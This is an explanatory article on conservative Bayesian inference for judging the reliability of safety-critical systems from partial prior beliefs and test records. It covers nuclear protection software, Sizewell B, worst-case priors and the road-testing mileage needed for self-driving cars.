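# Conservative Bayesian Inference from Partial Prior Beliefs about Safety

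## Failure probabilities, doubt and incomplete priors

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) is a statistical method for judging how reliable a critical system is when the assessor can supply only part of what a full Bayesian calculation needs. Bayesian statistics combines test results with a prior distribution, which spreads the assessor's belief over every possible value of an unknown quantity before the results come in. An engineer who assesses reactor protection software can rarely defend a full prior distribution, but she may have good grounds for saying "I am 90% confident that the system fails on at most one demand in a thousand". Given one or more such statements and the test results, CBI finds the least favourable answer that any prior distribution consistent with those statements would produce. Much of the work comes from the Centre for Software Reliability at City, University of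 London. The early examples were nuclear protection systems, and later work turned to self-driving cars.

### Chance in the world and doubt about the number

A demand is an occasion when a system has to act. A reactor's shutdown system, for example, faces a demand when the plant drifts into a dangerous state and the reactor has to be stopped. The probability of failure on demand (pfd), written P, is the chance that the system fails on a demand picked at random from those it will meet in service. This measure suits equipment that is idle most of the time. Engineers prefer failures per hour for control systems that work continuously and failures per mile for cars, but most of the reasoning also applies to those measures.

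A program that fails on one input will fail on that input every time until someone removes the fault. Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998) argued in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, the report of a study group on nuclear safety in Britain, that software failures still need a probability because nobody can predict which inputs the plant will supply. Nobody knows which untried inputs would trigger a failure either; engineers who knew would fix the fault. Even the range of possible inputs can be uncertain. The Ariane 5 rocket failed because it reused Ariane 4 software in launch conditions the software was not designed for. A fixed program in an unpredictable environment therefore fails at random, as far as any observer can tell, and P measures how often it fails.

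Statisticians call this kind of chance aleatory uncertainty. It would remain even if someone knew that P was exactly one in a thousand, because that person still could not say which demand would fail. In practice nobody knows P either, and doubt about its value is epistemic uncertainty, which evidence can reduce. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, express that doubt by treating P itself as a random quantity. An assessor's confidence in a claimed bound y then takes the form

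Pr(P ≤ y) = 1 − x,

where x is the doubt. A statement of this form is a confidence bound. "I am 99% confident that the pfd is at most 10⁻³" has y = 10⁻³ and x = 0.01. The one in a thousand describes the system and its surroundings; the 99% describes what the assessor knows. Two assessors with different evidence can reasonably hold different values of x about the same system.

Both uncertainties contribute to the probability that the system fails on the next demand, which is the average of P weighted by the assessor's beliefs. Suppose she is 99% sure that P is 10⁻⁴ and gives the remaining 1% to a bad system with P = 0.1. Her probability of failure on the next demand is then about 1.1 × 10⁻³, and the 1% of doubt contributes roughly ten times as much to it as the other 99% (calculated for this reference).

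### Sizewell B and "sufficient" confidence

This kind of doubt was central to the licensing of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station in the early 1990s. The station has a software-based primary protection system and a simpler hardware secondary system, either of which should be able to shut the reactor down. Operators cannot override the automatic shutdown for the first 30 minutes after a hazard begins, so the equipment has to be dependable without their help. According to a parliamentary answer in Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the nuclear inspectorate would withhold consent to use the software until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case, which is the documented argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to run.

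According to Bishop and colleagues, the original requirement for the primary system was a pfd no worse than 10⁻⁴. The evidence included the quality of the production process, tests, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it. Industry experts could not agree that this supported 10⁻⁴ with high enough confidence. A review of the wider plant safety case then found that 10⁻³ was enough, partly because a stronger claim could be made for the secondary system, which Littlewood and colleagues give as 10⁻⁴. The regulators accepted the primary system at the revised figure on qualitative evidence. Extensive statistical testing, done only after the licence was granted, supported 10⁻³ at a high level of confidence.

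The decision held up, but nobody had said how confident the assessor was in 10⁻³, how confident the regulator needed to be, or by how much confidence in 10⁻⁴ had fallen short. It was also unclear how being "sufficiently confident" in the number justified using it. If this meant 99% confidence, the plant's risk calculation still had to account for the remaining 1%. Bishop and colleagues recall an informal argument from the time that being reasonably confident of 10⁻⁴ made 10⁻³ cautious enough to treat as the true value. In their 2011 paper, they examine whether such reasoning can ever be valid and find that a single confidence bound supports much less than the argument requires.

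The 1998 study group asked the nuclear industry and its regulator to define how much confidence makes a safety case adequate. Its members discussed a principle called ACARP, "as confident as reasonably practicable", to accompany the established British rule that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Nobody had adopted it by the time of the 2011 paper. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has since given figures for part of the question in *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for its inspectors. The guide defines a "conservatively estimated" failure probability as one held with 95–99% confidence, and treats 10⁻⁴ as the lowest pfd that anyone can justifiably claim for a single computer-based safety system. These figures indicate roughly how much confidence to require, but an assessor still needs a way to calculate how much she has.

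### What a clean test record supports

The simplest calculation uses only test results. If demands are independent and the pfd is a constant P, the probability that a system survives n demands without failure is (1 − P)ⁿ. For P = 10⁻³ and n = 4,602, this probability is 0.01001 (own calculation), and it is lower for any larger P. On this basis, Bishop and colleagues say that 4,602 failure-free demands support a pfd below 10⁻³ with 99% confidence, which is correct to rounding.

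They assume that the failure detector, which testers call the oracle, is perfect, meaning that it reports a failure if and only if one occurred. They also assume that the test demands are representative, so that each kind of demand occurs as often in the test as it will in service. If the detector misses half of all failures at random, a system with P = 10⁻³ has a 10% chance of no reported failures over 4,602 demands, and the confidence drops from 99% to 90% (own calculation). If the test leaves out the rare plant conditions that trigger a fault, it will record no failures however long it runs.

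Supporting a failure probability ten times lower takes about ten times as many test demands. Littlewood and colleagues give figures of about 4,600 demands for 10⁻³ and 46,000 for 10⁻⁴, both at 99% confidence. Assuming five minutes per simulated demand and no breaks, those tests would take 16 days and 160 days, and testing for 10⁻⁵ would take more than four years (own calculation). The study group thought 10⁻⁴ was attainable for a protection system at considerable expense, but that levels orders of magnitude better were out of reach.

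Some industries have far stricter requirements. Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated the testing time for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. The mean time to failure is then about 10¹⁰ hours, so a single copy would run for over a million years, on average, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running in parallel, the expected wait for the first failure is 114 years. They also found that models that extrapolate from the rate at which debugging improves a program did not bring the testing time anywhere near a practical level.

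The requirement is not absurd. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that at a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Engineers may well build systems this reliable, but they cannot demonstrate that reliability by testing before the system enters service, so any case for it has to rest largely on other kinds of evidence.

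### Bayes' rule and the weight of the prior

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine that other evidence with a test record. Let F be the assessor's prior distribution for P, so that F(p) is her probability, before the test, that the pfd is at most p. After r failures in n demands, her confidence that P is no greater than a target bound b is

Pr(P ≤ b | r failures in n) = ∫₀ᵇ pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ dF(p) ÷ ∫₀¹ pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ dF(p).

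The factor pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ is proportional to the chance of the observed record if the pfd were p. The rule multiplies the prior weight on each value of p by that factor, and the division rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With no failures, the factor becomes (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to 1 for very small p and close to 0 for large p. A record without failures therefore makes a high pfd less probable, but does very little to distinguish a low pfd from a very low one.

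"Confidence" now has a different meaning from the one in the testing calculation. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes classical from Bayesian confidence. Classical confidence of 95% in a bound means that, if the true failure rate were worse than the bound, there would have been at most a 5% chance of a record this clean. Bayesian confidence of 95% means that the assessor, given everything she knows, assigns probability 0.95 to the bound being true. Safety decisions need something like the Bayesian figure, which requires a prior.

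People who read the classical figure as a probability are using a prior without having chosen one. Under a uniform prior for P between 0 and 1, for example, the smallest number of failure-free demands that gives 99% posterior confidence that P is below 10⁻³ is exactly 4,602 (own calculation). But this prior also implies that, before testing, there was a 50% chance that the system would fail on more than half of its demands. No one who had followed the development of reactor protection software would believe that. The unexamined prior is far too pessimistic in this case, but in others it can be too optimistic.

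Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that P is at most 10⁻³ and wants to know how confident she can be that P is at most 10⁻⁴. Her software requires a complete distribution. She might spread the 90% evenly between 0 and 10⁻³, or divide it equally among the ranges 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, with a smooth spread within each. Both choices look harmless and agree with her one stated belief. The table shows her confidence that P ≤ 10⁻⁴ under each, with the remaining 10% spread evenly above 10⁻³ (own calculation).

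| How she spreads the 90% | Before testing | After 1,000 demands, no failures | After 100,000 demands, 10 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly between 0 and 10⁻³ | 9% | 15% | 42% |
| Evenly by powers of ten from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ | 60% | 74% | 54% |

After a thousand failure-free demands, the answer is 15% or 74% depending on the prior, and nothing the assessor knows about the system favours either. Almost all of that gap existed before the first test. The two answers are much closer after the long record with ten failures, because such data are evidence against both much higher and much lower values of P. A safety assessor hopes never to have such data about dangerous failures, so she usually works with data for which the shape of the prior matters most.

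Using a prior that expresses total ignorance to avoid the choice does not work well either. Littlewood and Strigini described an unknown failure rate over time with gamma distributions, a standard family that keeps the algebra easy because updating a gamma prior gives another gamma distribution. The usual way to express ignorance is to make both parameters of the family as small as possible so that the data dominate. If the data contain no failures, however, the resulting distribution no longer has a total probability of 1 and cannot be used for prediction. They then used a flat prior over all rates, which they admitted was unrealistic. Under that prior, after a failure-free period of any length, the chance of surviving another period of the same length is only one half.

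Strong prior beliefs produce strong conclusions, but those conclusions come mainly from the beliefs, not the test. In one example, the requirement is a median time to failure of a million hours, and the system runs for a thousand hours without failure in the test. With one gamma prior that just meets the requirement after the test, the test raises the probability of surviving a million hours only from 46% to 50%.

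Zhao and colleagues observe that assessors commonly choose a distribution because it looks plausible or makes the mathematics convenient, but a complete distribution commits them to many assumptions they have no evidence for. These assumptions may do no harm when data are plentiful, but the conclusion can depend on them when there are few or no failures. The reasoning may then be dangerously unsound even though the arithmetic is correct.

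### Working from what the assessor can defend

Experts find it hard to describe their beliefs about a pfd completely. Bishop and colleagues add that it is hard to get even one or two pairs of a bound and a doubt from them, and that people are notoriously poor at judging the extreme tails of a distribution. An assessor may still be able to give one or two pairs. For example, she might be 80% confident that the pfd is at most 10⁻³ because she knows how earlier projects with similar quality practices turned out.

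A statement like that is a partial prior belief, which fixes some features of the prior distribution and leaves the rest open. Any complete distribution that agrees with all the stated beliefs is a feasible prior. Both priors in the table are feasible for "90% confident that P is at most 10⁻³", as are infinitely many others, including one that puts the entire 90% at exactly 10⁻³. The set of all feasible priors is the credal set.

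CBI starts with the partial beliefs that the assessor can justify. She then decides what she wants to know after the test, such as the probability that the next demand fails, her posterior confidence in a target bound b, or the chance of surviving the next m demands. In principle, she updates every feasible prior on the same test record by Bayes' rule and reports the least favourable answer, which is the highest probability of failure or the lowest confidence or chance of survival. In practice, a theorem usually identifies the feasible prior that produces this answer, called the worst-case prior, so she doesn't have to search an infinite set. Sometimes no single prior attains the extreme value and a sequence of feasible priors only approaches it, in which case CBI reports the limit.

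The worst-case prior depends on the question and on the test record, and it often looks strange, with all its weight on two or three values of P. An assessor who uses CBI claims only that her stated beliefs do not rule this prior out, not that she believes it. Comparing the results from half a dozen convenient priors would also make her less reliant on a single prior, but it would cover only the shapes she thought of.

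"Conservative" therefore has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary engineering use, and a different one from the 95–99% in ONR's guide. A CBI result is conservative in the sense that, under the same model of testing, no prior consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs would give a worse answer to the same question. It does not protect against a stated belief that the evidence doesn't support. If her evidence warrants 70% confidence in 10⁻³ and she enters 90%, CBI will find the worst case among priors that all put too much confidence in 10⁻³.

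A partial prior belief is sound if the assessor's evidence justifies it as stated. It can be sound even if the bound turns out to be false for the system. An assessor who is soundly 90% confident that P is at most 10⁻³ allows a 10% chance that P is larger, so she was not wrong to say 90% if P turns out to be larger.

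## What one confidence bound supports

Suppose an assessor believes with probability 1 − x that P is at most y, and will say nothing more about P. In 2011 Bishop and colleagues worked out the highest probability of failure on the next demand that is consistent with this belief. The probability of failure on the next demand is the expected pfd. It suits safety engineers because they can enter a single number in the risk calculation for a whole plant, whereas carrying a complete distribution for every component through the calculation would be very difficult.

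### Before any testing

The stated belief cuts the scale from 0 to 1 at y. A probability of 1 − x lies somewhere at or below the cut and the remaining x lies somewhere above it, but the assessor has not said where. Larger values of P raise the average, so the least favourable prior moves each portion to the top of its range. It puts 1 − x exactly at y and x at 1, which stands for a system that fails every time. The expected pfd is then

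(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

No feasible prior gives a higher figure, because values in the lower range are at most y and values in the upper range are at most 1. *Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007) had already presented this bound. The 2011 paper added test results.

The formula treats x and y alike, so a doubt of 1% raises the result as much as a claimed failure probability of 1%. In practice the doubt is usually far larger than the claimed bound, so it largely determines the result. The informal argument from Sizewell B was that reasonable confidence in 10⁻⁴ makes it safe to treat 10⁻³ as the true value. Setting x + y − xy equal to 10⁻³ with y = 10⁻⁴ gives x ≈ 0.0009, so the assessor would need 99.91% confidence in 10⁻⁴. A stronger claim about the system barely lowers the confidence she needs. With y = 10⁻⁵ she would need 99.90% (own calculation), and Bloomfield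 and colleagues note that she would need 99.9% even if she claimed the system was perfect.

Bishop and colleagues open their paper with a version of the argument in which someone is 99% confident that the pfd is no worse than 10⁻⁵ and therefore treats 10⁻³ as certain. On this bound alone, the expected pfd could be as high as 0.01001, about ten times 10⁻³ (own calculation). To support an expected pfd of 10⁻⁵ in the same way, an assessor would need more than 99.999% confidence in a bound below 10⁻⁵. Bloomfield and colleagues doubted that experts would ever express such confidence, or be believed if they did.

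A small experiment by the same authors gives some idea of what experts express. Twelve specialists judged a safety function from a published nuclear case study. Three doubters gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that its pfd was below 10⁻², and their judgments led to an overall pfd of about 0.01. Someone who knew only about the 90% confidence in that bound would have to allow for a pfd of 0.1 + 0.01 − 0.001 = 0.109, about eleven times as high (own calculation).

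That gap comes from how the formula treats the doubtful 10%. It assumes that a system that missed the target would fail every time, whatever the experts believed about how bad it might be. *New systems, inevitable doubt, actual risk*, a talk by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2023), has a similar example. A safety argument supports a probability of a mishap per mission of at most 10⁻⁶, and there is a 90% chance that the argument is correct. The risk on the first mission could then be anything from almost 0 to about 0.1. Quoting 10⁻⁶ as the upper limit leaves out the possibility that the argument is wrong, and some new airliners and nuclear reactors have proved less safe than their makers had argued.

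The same reasoning applies outside software. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) examines the safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, and adds a term for the possibility that the argument is flawed, equal to the probability of a flaw multiplied by the probability of disaster if there is one. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 contains a serious error, the first factor is far too large to ignore for a risk to everyone on Earth. This approach also requires an estimate of the second factor, which the bound x + y − xy avoids by setting that factor to 1.

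### After n demands without failure

Once a reactor shutdown system has handled one demand correctly, P cannot be 1, and Bayes' rule gives that value zero probability. If the assessor kept the prior that was worst before the test, with all her doubt at 1, a single success would remove that doubt and leave an expected pfd of exactly y. That prior is no longer the most pessimistic after the test, so she has to find the worst-case prior again.

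Bishop and colleagues prove that the new worst case also has only two points. Their proof starts by writing the expected pfd after n failure-free demands as

1 − E[(1 − P)ⁿ⁺¹] ÷ E[(1 − P)ⁿ],

where E is an average over the prior. The top of the fraction is the prior chance of surviving n + 1 demands and the bottom is the prior chance of surviving n, so the fraction is the chance of surviving one more. Now take the belief that lies at or below y, however the assessor might have spread it, and gather it at a single point that leaves the top of the fraction unchanged. Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of curved functions, implies that the bottom cannot fall. The fraction therefore cannot rise, and the expected pfd cannot fall. The same step works for the belief above y.

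The reason is that a test record filters a mixture. If the prior mixes better and worse systems, those that survive n demands are mostly the better ones, which raises the chance of surviving the next demand. A prior with all its belief at one point leaves nothing to filter. The worst case therefore needs just one point at or below y and one above it. The lower point belongs at y itself. Calling the upper one z, the expected pfd is

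h(z) = [(1 − x)(1 − y)ⁿ y + x(1 − z)ⁿ z] ÷ [(1 − x)(1 − y)ⁿ + x(1 − z)ⁿ],

and the worst case is the z between y and 1 that makes h(z) as large as possible.

A larger z does more harm if the system is that bad, but such a system was less likely to pass the test. The table shows this trade-off for an assessor who was 99% confident that P is at most 0.0005 and then saw 50 failure-free demands (own calculation).

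| Where the 1% of doubt sits (z) | Chance of surviving 50 demands | Weight on z after the test | Expected pfd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 95% | 0.98% | 0.000505 |
| 0.005 | 78% | 0.80% | 0.000536 |
| 0.0202 | 36% | 0.37% | 0.000573 |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.005% | 0.000505 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.000500 |

A system with P = 0.001 would very probably pass the test, but it is only twice as bad as the claim. One with P = 0.1 is 200 times as bad, but it would almost certainly have failed by now. The worst place to put the doubt is near 0.02, where a system fails about once in 50 demands and still has roughly a one in three chance of passing.

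Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solved a more general problem that contains this one. In the present case, their solution gives the same two-point prior and a short equation linking z to the worst-case expected pfd, written h*:

1 − h* = (1 − z)(n + 1) ÷ n.

Rearranging this shows that z exceeds h* by (1 − h*)/(n + 1), or roughly 1/(n + 1). For the assessor in the table, z is about 0.5 after one success, 0.02 after 50 and 0.0015 after 1,000 (own calculation). It falls because each length of record has its own worst case among the same feasible priors, and z is where that worst-case prior puts her doubt, not because her doubt about the system has moved to lower values.

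### How fast the bound falls

Bishop and colleagues tabulated the worst case for y = 0.0005. The table shows some of their results for prior confidence of 90% and 99%, alongside this report's own approximation, which is derived below.

| Failure-free demands (n) | 90% confidence | Approximation | 99% confidence | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100450 | – | 0.010495 | – |
| 1 | 0.026821 | 0.020938 | 0.003011 | 0.002358 |
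| 10 | 0.004235 | 0.004216 | 0.000852 | 0.000838 |
| 50 | 0.001278 | 0.001301 | 0.000573 | 0.000573 |
| 100 | 0.000891 | 0.000905 | 0.000537 | 0.000537 |
| 500 | 0.000578 | 0.000582 | 0.000507 | 0.000507 |
| 1,000 | 0.000539 | 0.000541 | 0.000504 | 0.000504 |

At 99% confidence, the bound starts at 21 times the claimed value and falls to within 15% of that value after 50 successes. At 90% confidence, getting that close takes between 500 and 1,000 successes.

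The approximation comes from looking at the excess of h(z) over y. Write t for (z − y)/(1 − y), the distance of z above y as a fraction of the distance from y to 1. The excess is then exactly

h(z) − y = (1 − y) × x t(1 − t)ⁿ ÷ [(1 − x) + x(1 − t)ⁿ].

When x and y are small, the factor 1 − y is close to 1 and the last term in the brackets is small beside 1 − x. Dropping both leaves x/(1 − x) multiplied by t(1 − t)ⁿ. By ordinary calculus, t(1 − t)ⁿ is largest at t = 1/(n + 1), where it equals 1/(n + 1) times (n/(n + 1))ⁿ. The second of these factors approaches 1/e, about 0.37, as n grows. The worst-case expected pfd is therefore

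h* ≈ y + [x/(1 − x)] ÷ [e(n + 1)].

For a single demand this is about a fifth too low, because (n/(n + 1))ⁿ is 0.5, not 0.37. It is within 2% of the published figures in the rows for ten or more demands.

The excess is proportional to x/(1 − x), the odds that the claim is false. Doubling the number of failure-free demands roughly halves the excess. Raising prior confidence from 90% to 99% cuts the odds from 1 to 9 down to 1 to 99, which reduces the excess about as much as multiplying the test length by 11. A more ambitious claim (a smaller y) held with the same confidence lowers the first term but hardly changes the excess. In the talk's example, where an argument for 10⁻⁶ has a 90% chance of being right, the operator would need about 39,000 safe missions before the worst case came down to 2 × 10⁻⁶ (own calculation).

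Less demanding targets need little testing. On prior belief alone, the Sizewell argument fails unless confidence in 10⁻⁴ reaches 99.91%. An assessor who is 99% confident of 10⁻⁴ needs only four failure-free demands to bring the worst-case expected pfd below 10⁻³, and one who is 90% confident needs 44 (own calculation). Four tests provide little evidence about rare failures, but they suffice here because, with only 1% doubt, only systems that fail on a large share of demands could push the average above 10⁻³. A system that fails once in 50 demands would probably pass all four tests, but at 1% probability it adds only about 0.0002 to the average. The result therefore depends almost entirely on whether the 99% confidence was sound. It also concerns the average of P, not how confident the assessor can be that P itself is below 10⁻³.

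The 2011 paper says that the bound can be "plugged in" to a wider safety case and that claims at the higher level will then also be conservative. This is correct when the plant's risk depends on the pfd of one uncertain system. It can fail when two systems back each other up and the same doubt applies to both. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that each of two systems has a pfd of at most 0.0005, and neither has any test record. Multiplying the two bounds of 0.010495 gives a probability of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ that both fail. But if both claims rest on the same argument, there could be a 0.01 probability that the argument is wrong and both systems are useless, which is about 90 times as high (own calculation). Bloomfield and colleagues had warned in 2007 that, in their experience, values that are conservative at one stage of an analysis are not necessarily conservative at later stages.

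The single-system case is easier and fairly common. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018) applied CBI to the same average for underwater vehicles in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*. They wanted to estimate the chance that a vehicle already in an unsafe state will fail catastrophically. Engineers normally redesign a robot after a catastrophic failure, which makes the old record obsolete, so the usable data contain no such failures.

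### Two separate kinds of caution

The second term in the approximation comes from placing all the doubt at the most harmful value that is still plausible after testing. This is very cautious at first and becomes less so as testing continues. An assessor could reduce the caution by arguing that even if her claim is wrong, it is not very wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of being sure that the error is at most a factor of 100, and say that such an assumption is harder to defend. With y = 0.0005, it would cap P at 0.05 and cut the initial bound at 99% confidence from 0.010495 to 0.000995. From the twentieth failure-free demand onwards it would make no difference, because z would already be below 0.05 (own calculation).

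The first term comes from the conservative choice to place all the favourable belief exactly at y. As n grows, z moves down towards y and the weight on it shrinks, so the expected pfd approaches y from above but never falls below it, however many tests succeed. If a plant needs a pfd of 0.0001 and the assessor's only belief concerns 0.0005, no amount of testing will let her support the requirement this way.

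That looks absurd when the record is long. By the classical calculation, a million failure-free demands would support a pfd below about 5 × 10⁻⁶ with 99% confidence. If P were 0.0005, the chance of such a record would be less than 10⁻²¹⁷ (own calculation). But Bayes' rule only compares the values that a prior allows, and the worst-case prior allows nothing below y, which is 0.0005 here. The record is overwhelming evidence against P = 0.0005, but it is even stronger evidence against the higher values in that prior, so the posterior probability concentrates at 0.0005.

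Bishop and colleagues accept that this goes too far as a description of anyone's opinion. They say that most people would take very many successes as evidence of a very low pfd, and that a real expert faced with such a record would probably find that the bound did not match her expectations. If asked, she would probably say that she could not describe her beliefs about values below y in detail but did not rule any of them out. They conclude that their assumption about that range is "too conservative to represent" her beliefs.

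The expert gave only one confidence bound, and adding that every value below y has some probability would not change the result. A prior can satisfy that condition and still put almost all of the probability close to y. For any fixed number of demands, such priors can come arbitrarily close to the original worst case. To get a result below y, she would have to quantify her belief about that range, for example by giving a probability that the system has no faults or a second, lower confidence bound.

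Salako and Muhammad show that when the record contains even one failure, a confidence bound alone supports no useful claim, and the worst-case expected pfd is 1 however many successes accompany the failure. The stated belief allows all of the 1 − x probability to sit at P = 0, which a failure rules out. Only the doubtful x remains, somewhere above y, and the assessor has stated no belief that keeps it away from P = 1. Priors that place it at values of P closer and closer to 1 drive the expected pfd towards 1, because no lower value remains for the successes to make more probable.

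CBI can be only as conservative as the assessor's stated beliefs and the observations allow. For this reason, Salako and Muhammad call it misguided to object to an answer of 1 on the grounds that a system with a million successes and one failure plainly works most of the time. They are right about the logic, but nobody could run a plant on that answer. An assessor who gets it has almost certainly left out a belief she could defend, and her next step is to state it and find the evidence for it.

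## How the question asked changes the worst case

An assessor may have to report more than the expected pfd. A regulator may want to know how sure the assessor is that P meets a target b, and an operator may ask for the probability that the system gets through its next m demands without a failure. With one confidence bound and one failure-free record, the assessor can give a worst-case answer to each question, but each answer comes from a different worst-case prior. These priors all put the favourable probability 1 − x exactly at y, but differ in where they put the doubtful x.

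The worst position for the doubt depends on how harm is measured. For the expected pfd, harm is proportional to P. For confidence in a bound b, all values of P above b are equally harmful. For survival, harm is the chance of at least one failure in m demands, which rises quickly with P and then levels off near 1. The worst position balances harm against the chance of passing the test, so it moves when the measure of harm changes. Salako and Muhammad therefore call the conservatism of CBI relative rather than absolute.

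### Confidence in a target

Take a target b that is no stricter than the assessor's own bound y. After n failure-free demands, her confidence that P ≤ b is A ÷ (A + B), where

A = ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dF(p) over values of p up to b,
B = ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dF(p) over values of p above b.

The least favourable prior makes A as small and B as large as her stated belief allows. Her doubt may lie anywhere above y. Any part of it between y and b adds to A, so the worst-case prior moves that part above b. A then comes only from the 1 − x at or below y. Since (1 − p)ⁿ falls as p rises, A is smallest when all of that belief sits at y. B is largest when the doubt sits as low as it can, immediately above b. The minimum confidence is therefore

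(1 − x)(1 − y)ⁿ ÷ [(1 − x)(1 − y)ⁿ + x(1 − b)ⁿ].

No feasible prior reaches this limit, because doubt placed exactly at b would meet the target. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) proved a more general theorem that also covers records with failures.

If b is below y, the minimum is zero. The assessor has said nothing that stops the whole 1 − x from sitting between b and y, where it misses the target, and no number of successful demands changes that. If b equals y, the two powers in the formula cancel and the minimum stays at 1 − x for any n. Testing can't raise her guaranteed confidence in the bound she started with, because her doubt may concern systems only slightly worse than y, which pass tests almost as often. (The theorem as printed gives zero at b = y, but the proof that Zhao and colleagues published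 in 2020 covers that case and agrees with 1 − x.)

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds. The worst-case odds that P meets the target are

[(1 − x)/x] × [(1 − y)/(1 − b)]ⁿ,

which for small y and b is close to [(1 − x)/x] × exp(n(b − y)). To reach a required confidence c, the assessor needs about

n = ln{[c/(1 − c)] × [x/(1 − x)]} ÷ (b − y)

failure-free demands. The numerator depends on how far her confidence has to rise, and the denominator on how far the target lies above her own bound.

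### How many miles without a death

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety, using the classical method and no prior knowledge. In the United States in 2013, human drivers had about 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ fatal events per mile, or one per 92 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least that safe, the classical method requires 275 million miles without a fatality.

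Zhao and colleagues asked what CBI would require for the same claim. They assumed that the developers aim for a car a hundred times safer than human drivers, so y = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ and b = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. They also assumed that the assessor has some confidence before road testing that the car meets that aim. Because a tyre or an engine can always fail, they set a lower limit of 10⁻¹⁵ on P, but this limit doesn't affect the result when the record contains no fatalities. Like the RAND study, they treated each mile as an independent trial with the same P.

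Both columns were calculated for this report. The middle column uses the formula above and matches the figures that Zhao and colleagues published for 90% and 10%. The right-hand column is for a different question, which is how many miles it takes to bring the worst-case expected fatality rate down to the human rate.

| Prior confidence that P ≤ y | Miles for 95% confidence that P ≤ b | Miles for a worst-case expected rate of b |
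|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million | 3.6 million |
| 50% | 273 million | 26 million |
| 10% | 476 million | 102 million |

Prior knowledge can therefore raise or lower the amount of evidence needed, so CBI, though conservative, does not always require more testing than other methods. An assessor with 90% confidence needs a quarter of the classical mileage, and one with 10% confidence needs almost twice the classical mileage.

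The 50% row comes close to the classical answer because the two methods set nearly the same condition when y is very small. With even prior odds, the test record alone has to produce the required odds of 19 to 1, so a car just above b must be about 19 times less likely than a car at y to have such a clean record. The classical method requires that a car at b have at most a 1 in 20 chance of a clean record. Someone who accepts the classical figure as a probability therefore reasons much like an assessor who thinks the car is equally likely to be excellent or to only just fail the target.

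In the 90% case, most of the final confidence comes from the prior belief, which gives odds of 9 to 1. Driving 69 million miles only about doubles those odds. The 90% is an assumption of the example, not a finding about any real vehicle. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a developer might support such a figure with evidence about a simpler safety subsystem that brings the car to a stop. The car's machine-learning core is hard to verify, but this subsystem may not need machine learning, and engineers can check it by conventional means. In their 2020 paper they add that a starting value could come from the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that proved free of safety faults in long use. Even so, 90% confidence in one fatal event per nine billion miles is a very strong claim to make before road testing.

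CBI's advantage over the classical method also shrinks as the target b approaches the developers' aim y. At 90% prior confidence, CBI requires more miles than the classical method when b is less than about 1.33 times y, and the requirement grows without limit as b falls to y (own calculation). The required mileage becomes practical for less demanding applications. Zhao and colleagues consider a vehicle, such as one that works in a restricted industrial area, with an aim of 10⁻⁴ failures per mile and a target of 10⁻³. With 90% prior confidence, 830 failure-free miles are enough for 95% confidence in the target, compared with 2,995 under the classical method (own calculation).

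The right-hand column shows how much the result depends on the question asked. With 90% prior confidence, 3.6 million miles are enough to guarantee that the expected fatality rate is no higher than the human one, but those miles raise the guaranteed confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers only from 90% to 90.3%. The average meets the target this early because most of the belief is in a rate a hundred times lower, which offsets much higher rates in the rest. A regulator who wants to limit the expected number of deaths should use the average. A regulator who wants to limit the chance of having approved a car more dangerous than a human driver should use the confidence figure, and will need nearly 20 times as many miles.

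### Surviving the next m demands

Bishop and colleagues said in 2011 that an assessor who wants a conservative estimate of the chance of surviving m future demands should look for the prior that makes this chance as low as possible. They called it incorrect to estimate the chance as (1 − h*)ᵐ, where h* is the worst-case expected pfd.

The shortcut does not give the exact worst case, but it does err on the safe side. The curve (1 − p)ᵐ bends upwards, so Jensen's inequality implies that its average is at least as high as its value at the average of p. For every feasible prior,

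E[(1 − P)ᵐ | record] ≥ (1 − E[P | record])ᵐ ≥ (1 − h*)ᵐ.

The second step holds because h* is the highest expected pfd that any feasible prior can produce. The shortcut is exact for m = 1, but for larger m it gives a lower figure than necessary, sometimes too low to be useful.

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that an interlock, a device that stops a machine when someone opens its guard, fails on at most one demand in a million. The interlock then handles 1,000 test demands without failure. Its worst-case expected probability of failure on demand (pfd) is now 4.0 × 10⁻⁵. The shortcut, which treats this value as the actual pfd, gives a 96.1% probability of surviving the next 1,000 demands, while the true worst-case probability is 97.3%. For the next 100,000 demands, the shortcut gives 1.8%, and the true worst case is 81.9% (own calculation).

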